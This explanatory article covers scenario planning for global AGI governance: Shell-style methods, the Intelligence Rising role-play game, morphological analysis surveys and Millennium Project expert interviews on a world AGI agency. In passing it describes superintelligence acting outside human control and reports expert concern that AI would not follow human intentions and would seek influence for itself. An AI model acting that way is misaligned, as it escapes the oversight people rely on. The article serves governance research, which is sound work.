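# Scenario planning for global governance of the transition from narrow AI to artificial general intelligence

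## Scenario planning and the step from narrow to general AI

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for an uncertain future by writing several accounts of what might happen and checking how plans would fare in each. Defence analysts and oil companies developed it in the decades after the Second World War. From about 2018, researchers, futurists and governments began to apply it to the question of how the world might govern a move from narrow artificial intelligence to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI works within a limited range of purposes, while AGI would handle new problems across most fields about as well as people do.

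### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The Millennium Project, a futures-research network, divides AI into three kinds in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) ranges from single-purpose tools, such as those that diagnose cancer or drive a car, to the generative AI that answers questions, writes code and summarises reports. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a general-purpose system that can learn, edit its own code and solve new problems autonomously, as well as people do or better. Given an objective, it could query data sources, telephone people and rewrite itself to gain an ability it lacked. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would set its own goals and act outside human control, in ways that people could not understand.

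Other writers define these terms differently. The essay *Keep the Future Human* uses "narrow" closer to its everyday sense, for systems that developers train for a specific task or family of tasks, rather than for a chatbot that drafts contracts and debugs software. It defines superintelligence by capability beyond that of human experts, whereas the Millennium Project defines it by independence. A machine that outperformed every living scientist but did only what its operators asked would therefore be superintelligent by the essay's definition but only AGI by the Millennium Project's. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives the common definition of AGI in its briefing *AGI*: a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This definition does not require the system to edit its own code.

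The step to AGI would need institutions that do not yet exist, partly because most present rules suit ANI. The Millennium Project points out that the principles published by UN bodies, governments and business associations mostly concern narrow systems, as does the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI. A narrow tool usually falls under an existing regulator that understands its purpose. Medical authorities can judge software that reads scans, and transport authorities can judge a self-driving car. A system that takes on any task has no natural regulator. If it also rewrites its own code, the version that an official approved last year may no longer exist. This explains one of the Millennium Project's more unusual recommendations, that an AGI should contain software that audits it continuously and connects it to the national authorities.

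The Millennium Project also argues that rules for AGI would have to be in place before superintelligence emerges. It concedes that people may be unable to control that emergence directly, but thinks they can still regulate how developers create, license and use AGI. Without such rules, it fears, many AGIs from many governments and companies would keep rewriting themselves and interacting until they produced superintelligences. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the UN from the same organisation, Glenn adds that even an international agreement on good starting conditions for AGI would need a global system to enforce it. These arguments depend heavily on the idea that AGI leads to superintelligence. Someone who doubts that has less reason to want a new world agency, though regulators could still approve one version of a system and get another.

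Proposals for such institutions fall into a few recurring types. One is an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Millennium Project wants the designers of such an agency to learn from the verification mechanisms of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, although the biological weapons convention has no inspectorate. A scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would assess research for governments but would not carry out inspections. The Millennium Project also describes an "IPCC-like" system that monitors compliance with licences, though the IPCC has never done this. A treaty on computing power would regulate hardware. In one version, the most powerful AI chips would be kept in a limited number of computing centres under international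 supervision, and every party to the treaty would have the same rights of access. Under a system of national licensing, each state would license the AGI systems on its territory and a UN agency would certify the state's licensing procedure. Advocates of decentralised development want AGI to emerge from the interactions of many organisations and developers and, like the Internet, to have no owner.

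### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one possible course of events, not necessarily the most likely one, with its causes and consequences. A scenario set is a group of scenarios that planners write together to cover different possibilities. A forecaster, by contrast, predicts what will happen or estimates how probable it is.

Most forecasting models project past trends forward. Analysts can vary an assumption such as GDP growth to get high, medium and low results, but the model's account of how the system works stays fixed, so it becomes less reliable as the world changes. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for officials from the UK Government Office for Science, makes this objection and depicts the future as a cone that widens with distance from the present. Pierre Wack, who had led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that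 forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. They work while tomorrow resembles today and fail at the big shifts, when companies need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

AI is particularly hard to forecast because forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases, and there are no past transitions to AGI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, has collected evidence on the difficulty. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that its predictions about AI were slightly better than chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic found a better record on a different set of questions but agreed that AI questions are harder than most. When the Forecasting Research Institute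 brought together domain experts and people with strong forecasting records, their estimates of AI risk did not converge after months of debate. Convergence Analysis concludes that scenarios should complement forecasts, partly by showing which questions are worth forecasting.

Scenario planning requires rough judgements of probability, although Shell's style of it "has never really been about predicting the future", according to Harvard Business Review (2013). A planner who leaves a future out of the set has judged it implausible. Wack made such judgements openly. He separated uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened (or almost certainly will) but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares within about a week. By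 1973 Wack considered a steep rise in the oil price to be predetermined, and left open only its timing, its size and how governments and companies would react.

### From RAND to Shell

Wack took the method from Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation in California. Art Kleiner writes in *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business) that in the late 1940s Kahn began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and that Leo Rosten, an acquaintance from the film world, suggested calling them scenarios. By the mid-1960s Kahn was turning out dozens of possible futures at a time, often by computer.

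*Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2020), a history drawn from the Shell planners' archive, dates the company's first scenario exercise to 1967. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined a Hudson Institute study, led by Kahn, of the world to the year 2000. The study produced two futures. In one, which Shell renamed the "Belle Epoque", free trade and growth continued. In the other, the "world of internal contradictions", governments took control of energy and the big oil companies declined.

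Shell's 1972 scenarios anticipated a disruption of the oil supply in 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973. Business writers have admired the scenarios ever since, with some exaggeration. By Wack's own count, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Shell also took the scenarios to British and American policymakers to warn them about OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and Andersson reads the whole exercise as an attempt to shape people's expectations about the future of oil. Scenario writers may have a stake in the outcome, and the AI companies, governments and campaigners who write about AGI certainly do.

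### The steps, on a small example

Handbooks differ in detail, but a typical exercise has five steps: choose the question and the horizon, list the driving forces, select the key uncertainties, write the scenarios, and test policies against them. Suppose a foreign ministry in 2026 wants to know which international arrangement for AGI to support.

The ministry begins with what the Government Office for Science calls the scoping question. The question should be broad, because a study of the future of the car will miss changes that a study of mobility would catch. The horizon, the year in which the scenarios end, should be well past the next election, ten or twenty years away or more. The ministry chooses 2046. It should also write down its definition of AGI and its test of success, for example, that no AGI operates without independent inspection. Otherwise, nobody will be able to compare its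 scenarios with anyone else's.

The next step is to identify the driving forces, the trends and pressures that could change the answer. Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started its AI scenarios with 25 candidates, including chip supply, a public backlash, theft of AI models and a Chinese move against Taiwan. The ministry's list would be much the same.

The planners select key uncertainties from the list, meaning variables that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. In the simplest method, they take two, give each two contrasting values and combine them into four scenarios. The ministry chooses the speed of AI progress and the number of AGI developers. Convergence Analysis reports that the economist Korinek used two timelines, AGI in about five years and AGI in about twenty, which the ministry can borrow as its values for speed. For the number of developers, it can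 adapt Centre for Future Generations' test for a "clear front-runner", a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. The two values are then one clear front-runner or several developers at about the same level.

In *Head start*, the ministry's story of fast progress with one leader, a single company reaches AGI in 2031. Diplomats have a draft treaty that nobody has signed, and the company's home government sets the terms alone. In *Crowded sprint*, six developers in three countries reach AGI within months of one another, and each government rushes to license its own firms for fear of losing the market to its neighbours. Progress is slower in *Long monopoly*, and governments have until the mid-2040s to build an agency, but by then one consortium holds nearly all the relevant computing capacity and the dispute is over who else may use it. In *Patchwork*, progress is just as slow and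 dozens of developers reach AGI at about the same time, so inspectors have had plenty of time to prepare but have far too many sites to visit. None of the four stories starts with an agency in place, and whether one is created depends on how events unfold.

Last, the ministry tests its options against each story, a step the Government Office for Science calls policy stress-testing or wind-tunnelling. The options might be national licensing under a UN agency and a treaty that puts the most powerful chips in supervised centres. Licensing takes years to set up because the UN agency must examine every state's procedure. The chip treaty concerns fewer sites and could start sooner, but it becomes less effective if many developers learn to manage with fewer chips. The scores below, out of ten, are fictitious. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy for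 that scenario.

| Scenario | Licensing: score | Chip treaty: score | Licensing: regret | Chip treaty: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start (fast, one leader) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Crowded sprint (fast, several) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Long monopoly (slow, one leader) | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Patchwork (slow, several) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the ministry regards a score of 4 as acceptable, the chip treaty is robust, meaning it does acceptably well across the scenarios, while licensing fails in both fast worlds. But the treaty's largest regret is 4 and licensing's is 3, so a minister who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose licensing. Scenario planning does not supply a rule for choosing between policies, so the same scenarios and scores can support either one.

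Wack would have found this grid unhelpful, because his own first attempt, at Shell's French company, looked just like it. That grid combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil market. He found that crossing obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting advice. Studying the actors was more useful. Shell's planners compared each oil-exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend the revenue usefully. No country had plenty of both, so none had a strong reason to pump as much as the industry was counting on. The ministry could similarly work out whether each developer and government would gain from letting inspectors in.

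The problem also has more than two variables. Speed and the number of developers may not be independent, since very fast progress could stretch a small lead into a large one. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason directly through every combination of at most about four to six variables, depending on how many values each can take. Centre for Future Generations kept nine of its 25 variables and treated each as a yes-or-no matter, which gives 512 combinations. Its staff threw out those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into ten main narratives and wrote these up year by year, without assigning likelihoods. This method covers more variables than a grid does, but it relies on many small judgements about plausibility that a reader cannot easily check.

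### Exploratory and normative scenarios

The ministry's four stories are exploratory: each starts from given conditions and asks what could happen. The writers of a normative scenario begin at the other end, with a future they want, and describe how the world might reach it. The Government Office for Science teaches this as visioning, followed by backcasting, in which planners work out the steps back from the preferred future to the present. Convergence Analysis asks AI researchers for "theories of victory", plausible accounts of how humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. (Wack used "exploratory" in another sense, for early scenarios that help planners understand a system before they write the ones on which managers will act.)

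One set of scenarios can serve both exploratory and normative purposes. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios for British officials. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that departments should test their plans against all five and can also pick a desirable one and work backwards from it. The difference between the two purposes still matters when a scenario ends with a working UN agency. An exploratory scenario could have ended without the agency, so the causes that produce it are worth examining. A normative scenario includes the agency because its writers wanted one, so the agency's success in the scenario is not evidence that a real one would succeed.

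### The Delphi method

Scenario writers often collect expert opinion before they start, and many use the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds. Answers are anonymous, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one. The Government Office for Science recommends a panel of about 12 to 16 people, although Britain's Food Standards Agency invited 300 to a study of the food system. In the first round, each expert offers around ten ideas on the scoping question. The organisers group similar answers and send the list back, and each expert picks the ten most important. In the third round, the experts score the most popular issues, perhaps 40% of the list, out of ten, and the organisers average the scores. The process ideally takes three to six months.

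Participants in a Real-Time Delphi see one another's answers online and can revise their own as often as they like until the survey closes, rather than answering in rounds. The Millennium Project ran its survey on AGI governance this way between 15 November and 31 December 2023. This method is faster and can handle hundreds of people, but the organisers lose some control over what each participant has seen. The averages combine answers from people who responded on the last day and may have read everyone else's comments with answers from people who responded on the first day, never came back, and read almost none.

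Either form of Delphi measures what a panel thinks. The Government Office for Science warns that a narrow panel invites groupthink. Even with a broad panel, the wording of the questions can affect the answers, as it did in a large survey of AI experts by Grace and colleagues, which Convergence Analysis cites. Experts' ratings of how effective a UN agency for AGI would be may therefore depend partly on how the organisers described the agency.

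## First exercises, 2018–2024: role-play games and lists of uncertain variables

The governments and companies that build AGI would be affected by one another's decisions, whereas members of a Delphi panel only see one another's opinions. A government's willingness to sign a treaty, for example, depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Some researchers therefore ran role-play games in which people acted as competing governments and companies. Others described the future as a list of uncertain variables and searched combinations of their values for plausible worlds.

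### Why role-play

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin 2024), first published in a journal in 2019, compares the tools people use to imagine a future with AI, from novels to expert surveys. Shahar Avin, who works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, is wary of stories by a single author. Novelists and screenwriters have to entertain, find robots easier to show than algorithms, and aren't held to account if they mislead the public. Specialists who write non-fiction argue more carefully because their reputations are at stake, but each tends to see the part of the problem that their own discipline covers, and their predictions have fared poorly. Surveys cancel out some individual biases, but they record what respondents believe and not why.

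In a role-play, people with different knowledge take opposing parts and work out the story together. Avin found few realistic role-play games about AI and asked for more. He does not claim that role-play is better than every other tool, because it depends heavily on the players' expertise and on the facilitator, who runs the game and decides what the players' actions lead to.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites experiments in which people tried to predict the decisions that parties to real conflicts had made. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the parties' positions. Groups who took on the roles and interacted with one another predicted the decisions much more accurately. The experimenters could check these predictions against what had happened, but nobody can yet do that for a game about AGI. The experiments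 therefore give some reason to try role-play, but they do not show that its results about AGI are accurate.

### How Intelligence Rising works

The game that became *Intelligence Rising* began in July 2017 as a role-play without fixed rules. Players chose roles, and the facilitator decided the results of their actions. In one session, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The session ended in the fictional year 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, China preparing to found a small city on Mars, and a newly built AGI that insiders rated anywhere from 25% to 75% likely to be safe. After more than 30 events, Avin and colleagues had covered a wide range of topics but found it hard to identify patterns, so they developed a more structured version.

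*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes that version. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In an early form with eight players, each government had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory.

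In each turn, the teams negotiate and then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team may take two policy actions that it devises itself, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and it also decides how to use its AI research capacity. It can keep either kind of move secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, considering each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and rolls dice where the result is uncertain. A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10. Every two turns, or four years in the story, a dice roll weighted by events decides an American presidential election.

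Technology advances along a "tree", a chart of which discoveries must come before others. The tree in the 2020 online version has two branches, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams spend research capacity to reach the next level and to turn discoveries into products. The products bring harms, called "concerns", that someone must then deal with. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI (RTAI), which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team can build it as AGI, defined in the game as an agent that pursues goals, or as a suite of AI services.

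Play usually ends when at least one team deploys RTAI. The facilitator asks the team whether it would rather wait, then rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy at once, each gets a separate roll, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. Occasionally a game ends earlier because one side gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions everyone loses. The story has no standard end year, and sessions of the early, unstructured game covered between 4 and 16 years.

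### What happened in 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, then led a session in which the three pooled and grouped what they remembered and settled on twelve recurring patterns.

Races between companies were among the most regular patterns in the games. When research was public, the companies almost always raced, and they urged governments to take safety seriously while leaving their own safety work until late. The Chinese company and the Chinese government usually acted as one team. American companies also worked with Washington, often in return for favourable regulation, but they acted without their government's knowledge more often than the Chinese company did. Several teams frequently reached RTAI on the last turn. In almost every game, the facilitator offered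 the deploying team the chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from deploying RTAI, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the trailing bloc expects the leader's RTAI to end its independence. Good safety work by the leader did not remove that fear. The facilitators came to believe that an advance agreement to preserve every state's autonomy, democratic or not, was critical to a good outcome. They say they do not know what would hold the leader to such an agreement once it had RTAI.

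No team plays an international body, so the players have to create any institution for governing AGI through bargaining. They mostly produced national ones. The American government and its companies tended to form partnerships in mid-game, and China often nationalised its company towards the end. Governments were slow to regulate, and some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were pursuing RTAI. By the fourth turn, global stability had typically fallen to 2 or 3.

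Only a few games produced a treaty to slow RTAI down or develop it jointly. In those games, the facilitator could indicate how easy cheating would be, given the effort the parties had put into verification, and then ask each party in private whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Games went best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and signed agreements with strict verification. Some groups also agreed to pause before anyone reached AGI. This often prevented a catastrophe, although the facilitators thought it less realistic. Even after a successful treaty, a dice roll typically decided whether the finished system was safe.

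### How much the games can show

The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, recalled the sessions and wrote them up. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Their recollections are not independent, because they had been exchanging lessons for years. They mostly report frequencies as "most games" or "quite a few", without a count. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say efforts to recruit a more varied group of facilitators are under way.

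Some of the patterns also follow from the rules. The designers made companies pull ahead unless governments acted early, so slow governments in the game are weak evidence that real ones would be slow. Choices that the rules left open, such as refusing to delay deployment and cheating on treaties, are more informative, though the setting may have influenced even these. A game lasted between four and five hours on average, and a player who delays RTAI in the last half hour may never see how the story ends. Players also do not have to live with the results of their decisions, as real ministers would.

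The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe or North America rather than ministers, though at least 39 games included some who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Eight games were fully remote. Of the others, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The facilitators observed that players on the Chinese team took safety at least as seriously as those on the American team and behaved more predictably, but this mainly shows how Westerners interested in AI risk imagine the Chinese government.

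The choice of teams limits what the games can show about international institutions. In early experiments, extra teams that had no AI laboratory and no power to regulate one could do little and rarely affected the outcome. This may be true of the UN today, but it doesn't show how an agency with inspectors and the legal power to stop a training run would fare. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that drew on research into governing advanced AI. They excluded the games that used it from the study, so the published results come from the version with less detail about governance.

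The game was more accurate about the pace of AI progress. Its designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly so that the politics would still look familiar by the end. By 2024, they found that this pace was surprisingly close to what had happened. They had not foreseen how much small start-ups would contribute. Other groups have since adopted role-play, including the AI Futures Project, which uses its own tabletop exercise.

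### From players to variables

In 2024 Convergence Analysis reviewed ways to search possible futures more systematically. It recommends using scenarios because AI is so hard to forecast, but such a search can also show where a forecast would help. For example, if a licensing scheme fails only when AGI arrives within five years, it is worth some effort to estimate the probability of AGI arriving that soon.

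Convergence Analysis calls the key uncertainties "strategic parameters". A parameter can be a fixed circumstance for one actor and a choice for another. For example, a small company must accept an international safety standard that a large government can negotiate.

When there are few variables, planners can reason through every case. The AI company Anthropic varied only the difficulty of making AI safe and gave it three values: optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. Crossing these with three assumptions about when AGI arrives gives nine scenarios. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI advanced, used four variables with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations. They assessed the law against each variable separately. Convergence Analysis points out that this misses effects that appear only when variables are combined.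 For example, most people would prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but the earlier date might be better if AGI were easy to make safe.

The planners also need a test of success, and a calculation from Convergence Analysis helps provide one. If an institution holds the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A plan that only keeps the risk constant will therefore fail eventually, so a good plan should reduce the risk each year.

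### Nearly ten million futures

Ten variables with five values each give 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Spending one minute on each, without breaks, would take about eighteen and a half years.

Planners get around this by judging pairs of values instead of whole futures. Ten variables with five values each form 45 pairs of variables, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so a panel has 1,125 judgements to make. The technique is called general morphological analysis, and the step that removes inconsistent combinations is called cross-consistency assessment. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what signs of future technology might be visible from space, scored each pair of values from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and kept only those that scored 2 or 3. The researchers used a language model to suggest arguments but made the final judgements themselves.

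Suppose a panel decides that AGI within three years cannot be combined with an AGI inspection agency that has already operated for ten. The other eight variables can still take any value, so this rejection removes 5^8 = 390,625 combinations, or 4% of the total. Later rejections remove fewer, because earlier ones have already removed some of the same combinations. If the panel rejects 3 of the 25 value pairs for every pair of variables, and the rejections fall at random, an average of 9,765,625 × 0.88^45, or about 31,000 combinations, will remain. If it rejects 5 of the 25, the average is about 425. Real rejections are not random, but the arithmetic shows that a slightly stricter panel would keep far fewer futures.

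Judging values in pairs can also fail to rule out impossible futures. For example, any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot: AGI needs more computing power than any one country has, countries do not share their computing power, and somebody has built AGI. A careful planner would therefore reread the remaining combinations before using them.

Finally, the planners group the remaining combinations. Two combinations that differ in only one variable out of ten are probably versions of the same story, so software can sort them by similarity. The planners then write a narrative for each group. They also choose the number of groups, so a final set of four scenarios does not mean that the future divides naturally into four.

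### The survey by Kilian and colleagues

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey applied morphological analysis to advanced AI on a larger scale. All three were at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. They chose 14 variables ("dimensions") and 47 possible values ("conditions"). Six variables concern the technology, such as how capable and general it is and how fast it improves. Three cover competition and risk, and five cover control, including who leads development, in which region, and which international governance bodies exist when advanced AI arrives.

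The reported total is 15,116,544 combinations. The printed multiplication uses four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three, which gives that total but only 46 conditions. If one of the three-condition dimensions had a fourth, there would be 20,155,392 combinations. The difference hardly matters in practice, since either total is far more combinations than anyone could read.

Experts from the public and private sectors rated each condition for its likelihood and its impact on security and stability. Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings for every pair of conditions, removed logically inconsistent pairs and clustered the rest. Morphological analysis normally relies on a small group that discusses the pairs, so the survey brought in a wider range of opinion. But the experts rated each condition separately, so the average for a pair, such as a fast takeoff and the present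 style of AI, does not measure how likely they thought the two were to occur together.

The result was four narrative scenarios: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". Kilian and colleagues found that experts had become less certain about a future with one powerful AI agent and more confident in futures with many interacting systems. The experts were also increasingly concerned that AI would fail to follow human intentions or would seek influence for itself.

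Convergence Analysis praises this method for reducing millions of combinations to four that a person can think through, but objects that the clusters come from expert forecasts and so can't predict any better than those forecasts. This is a problem for anyone who took up scenario planning because the forecasts were unreliable. The four scenarios are still useful for showing what these experts thought plausible, and a planner could test whether a policy works in all four without treating any of them as likely.

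### How an institution gets into the story

The survey and the game treat institutions differently. Kilian and colleagues treat an international body as one of the conditions that make up a scenario. Their method can pair it with every kind of AI leader and every speed of progress, including combinations that no group of players would think to try. A table of conditions contains no sequence of events, though. A planner who finds a strong UN agency in a plausible combination still does not know who proposed it, why rival governments accepted it or whether it was ready before AGI arrived. In *Intelligence Rising* the players have to answer these questions, because a treaty exists only if opposing teams agree to it. But 43 games cover a tiny part of the possible futures, and each is one chain of choices by a few people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)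 reports sceptics' objection that individually plausible steps in a detailed scenario can add up to an implausible whole, and a critic could object to any single game on the same grounds.

According to Convergence Analysis, Clarke and colleagues drew a causal diagram of 26 parameters, showing how they affect one another and the chance of an existential catastrophe. A planner can represent a policy as a change to one parameter and trace its effects. Convergence Analysis considers the diagram fragile because so much has to be right at the outset and a simple causal diagram is unlikely to capture a complex, unprecedented process.

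The gap between the two methods remained in August 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that planners should model AI futures as branching paths on which technology and society change each other, so that a public backlash, for example, could alter what companies build next. It describes social mechanisms that might create the branches, but acknowledges that it does not yet offer a systematic procedure for building scenarios from them.

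## Expert interviews and a vote on five governance models, 2021–2024

The Millennium Project started with institutions for governing AGI. Its researchers collected designs, asked experts about them, and left the scenarios until last. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, players had to invent any such institution during the game, and Kilian and colleagues treated international bodies as one of 14 variables.

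### Seven options

By 2021, the project's chief executive, Jerome Glenn, was listing ways to govern AGI. In a later paper for the European Commission's research planners, he gave seven options, each with a drawback.

| Option | How it would work | Drawback, in Glenn's view |
|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization (WTO) | An international body enforces the rules | Probably too static for AGI |
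| Panel like the IPCC | Scientists advise while states sign treaties | Has not led to a governance system for the climate |
| Online collective intelligence | A live information system influences which AGIs people choose | No proof that information is enough |
| Coordinating committees | National sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums put pressure on developers | Too many ways to avoid the standards |
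| Audit and licensing standards | The UN or technical bodies set standards, and licences affect what people buy | All countries would have to ratify an agreement |
| Existing agencies | The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), the WTO and the UN's intellectual property agency each take a part | Would not cover every AGI |
| "TransInstitution" | A decentralised, partly autonomous body brings governments together with businesses, academics and NGOs | Hardest to establish, because the idea is new |

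Glenn thought the TransInstitution might be the most effective of the seven. Any system would have to adapt as fast as AGI changed, apply everywhere and exist before AGI did. He admitted that each condition seemed infeasible and all three together impossible, but people had once thought the same about landing on the moon. He expected a treaty and a working system to take ten or twenty years or more, and some experts expected AGI within the same period. He suggested that the EU save time by drafting its own treaty text and offering it to other countries.

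The paper also contains three short sketches of the future. In the first, the United States and China realise that governments and companies are neglecting safety as they race to build AGI, and they reach an agreement as the Americans and Soviets did over nuclear weapons. A UN agency then uses its own AGI to help govern the others, because nothing else can keep up with them. In the second, people merge with AI through brain implants. In the third, governments hurry into a treaty that has no enforcement powers, and a superintelligence emerges unnoticed from the interactions of many AGIs.

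Glenn gives no end year for any of these sketches. In them, AGI solves new problems about as well as humans do and pursues goals that humans set, and states and companies are racing to build it. He judges success by whether superintelligence benefits humanity. The UN agency in the first sketch emerges during the story, but the only cause Glenn gives is that everyone came to see the danger. In several of the role-play games, the players also saw the danger and signed a treaty, but then cheated on it.

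### Phase 1: 55 people and 22 questions

The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) covers the first phase of the study. A steering committee wrote 22 questions about how AGI might emerge, which values it should have, how to govern it and how to enforce the rules. The researchers then gathered the views of 55 people from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, researchers at Chinese companies and six people who remained anonymous.

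Many of them never sat down with an interviewer. Slides from a planning meeting that November, The Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), give about 25 interviews and another 30 people whose views the researchers "documented". Some people sent written answers, and the researchers took other views from published statements. Altman's came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. Where someone had not answered the questions directly, the researchers decided which question a statement belonged under, so the report is partly an anthology. (It also prints an answer from ChatGPT, which is not among the 55.)

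The Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, helped pay for this phase. The institute's Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark are listed as contributors. This doesn't seem to have made the report one-sided, since some other contributors wanted no regulation at all.

### Whether a world agency could work

Irakli Beridze, who worked on AI at a UN research institute on crime, wanted companies and the countries leading in AGI to negotiate a treaty at the UN. The treaty would need a verification system that everyone trusted. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, feared that 193 jurisdictions would each write their own rules and proposed an organisation modelled on the IAEA. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that China would negotiate. He pointed out that the Cold War powers had signed nuclear treaties while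 they were still enemies, because each had more to lose by refusing.

An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Sciences thought that serious global cooperation was impossible, that the United States and China would do anything to lead, and that the most one could expect was a set of similar regional systems. They also suspected that someone could design a "global" system to keep the current leader ahead without anybody noticing. This objection is stronger than a general distrust of the UN. A rule that freezes AI development, for example, also preserves the developers' ranking, so a country in third place has a reason to refuse even if it believes that AGI is dangerous.

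Ben Goertzel, the chief executive of the decentralised AI platform SingularityNET, thought governments were too slow to keep up with AI. He expected voluntary agreements among companies and laboratories to adapt faster, though he expected companies to break them. David Kelley of AGI Lab went further and wanted to remove all regulation of AI.

Several people compared AI with nuclear technology, but Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat said that when governments created the IAEA, the bomb already existed and everybody knew what it did. Building one took rare materials and specialised equipment, whereas AI researchers publish their methods openly, many people can get the hardware, and no clear line separates safe uses from dangerous ones. Hogenhout still thought an agency could help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called something like the IAEA a start, but thought regulators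 would eventually have to require computer chips that cannot run a program without proof of its safety.

### How much force to allow

Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute suggested ordinary powers for a regulator: inspections, fines and sanctions. An anonymous retired expert from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, argued that these would not be enough. Most international regimes survive a few violations, the expert said, but this one would have to work perfectly because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. The expert therefore thought the international community would need the right to invade a country and replace its leaders.

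Goertzel agreed about the force required but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that as AI advanced, a given level of intelligence would need fewer computers, so nobody could control the development of AGI worldwide without a police state like the one in *1984*. He and the unidentified OECD expert differed mainly on how likely extinction is. The OECD expert thought a global surveillance dictatorship arguably better than extinction, but wanted strict checks on the agency and a mandate limited to preventing extinction. Goertzel feared governments and large corporations more, and wanted to spend the money on decentralised AI.

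The Millennium Project's press text on the findings, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*, mentions that enforcement may need military capabilities. This could mislead readers about the experts' general view, because many of the people quoted wanted much weaker powers or none.

### Research or use

The experts also disagreed about what to regulate. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted auditors to examine how people use AI systems and to leave research alone, because researchers need freedom to find out how to make AI safe. A member of a Chinese technology association wanted governments to let companies develop AGI first and to intervene after serious misuse. Tallinn preferred to limit how many computing operations a developer may use to train a system, since an auditor can measure that number. He accepted that this limit would be cruder than judging what a system can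 do.

In *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, a presentation with the same title as the report, Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023) summarised many respondents' view as leaving the development of AGI alone and controlling who uses it. Some members of a Finnish group that discussed the presentation found this alarming. They also objected that the 55 respondents were overwhelmingly men and mostly from the United States or China, and asked whether people from poorer countries or the Nordic welfare states would have answered differently.

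The Phase 1 report groups the views by question and does not weigh them, so readers can see what the 55 experts disagreed about but not how common each view was. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* records that three of the experts, Bengio, Russell and Tallinn, later sat on a UN expert panel on AGI that Glenn chaired.

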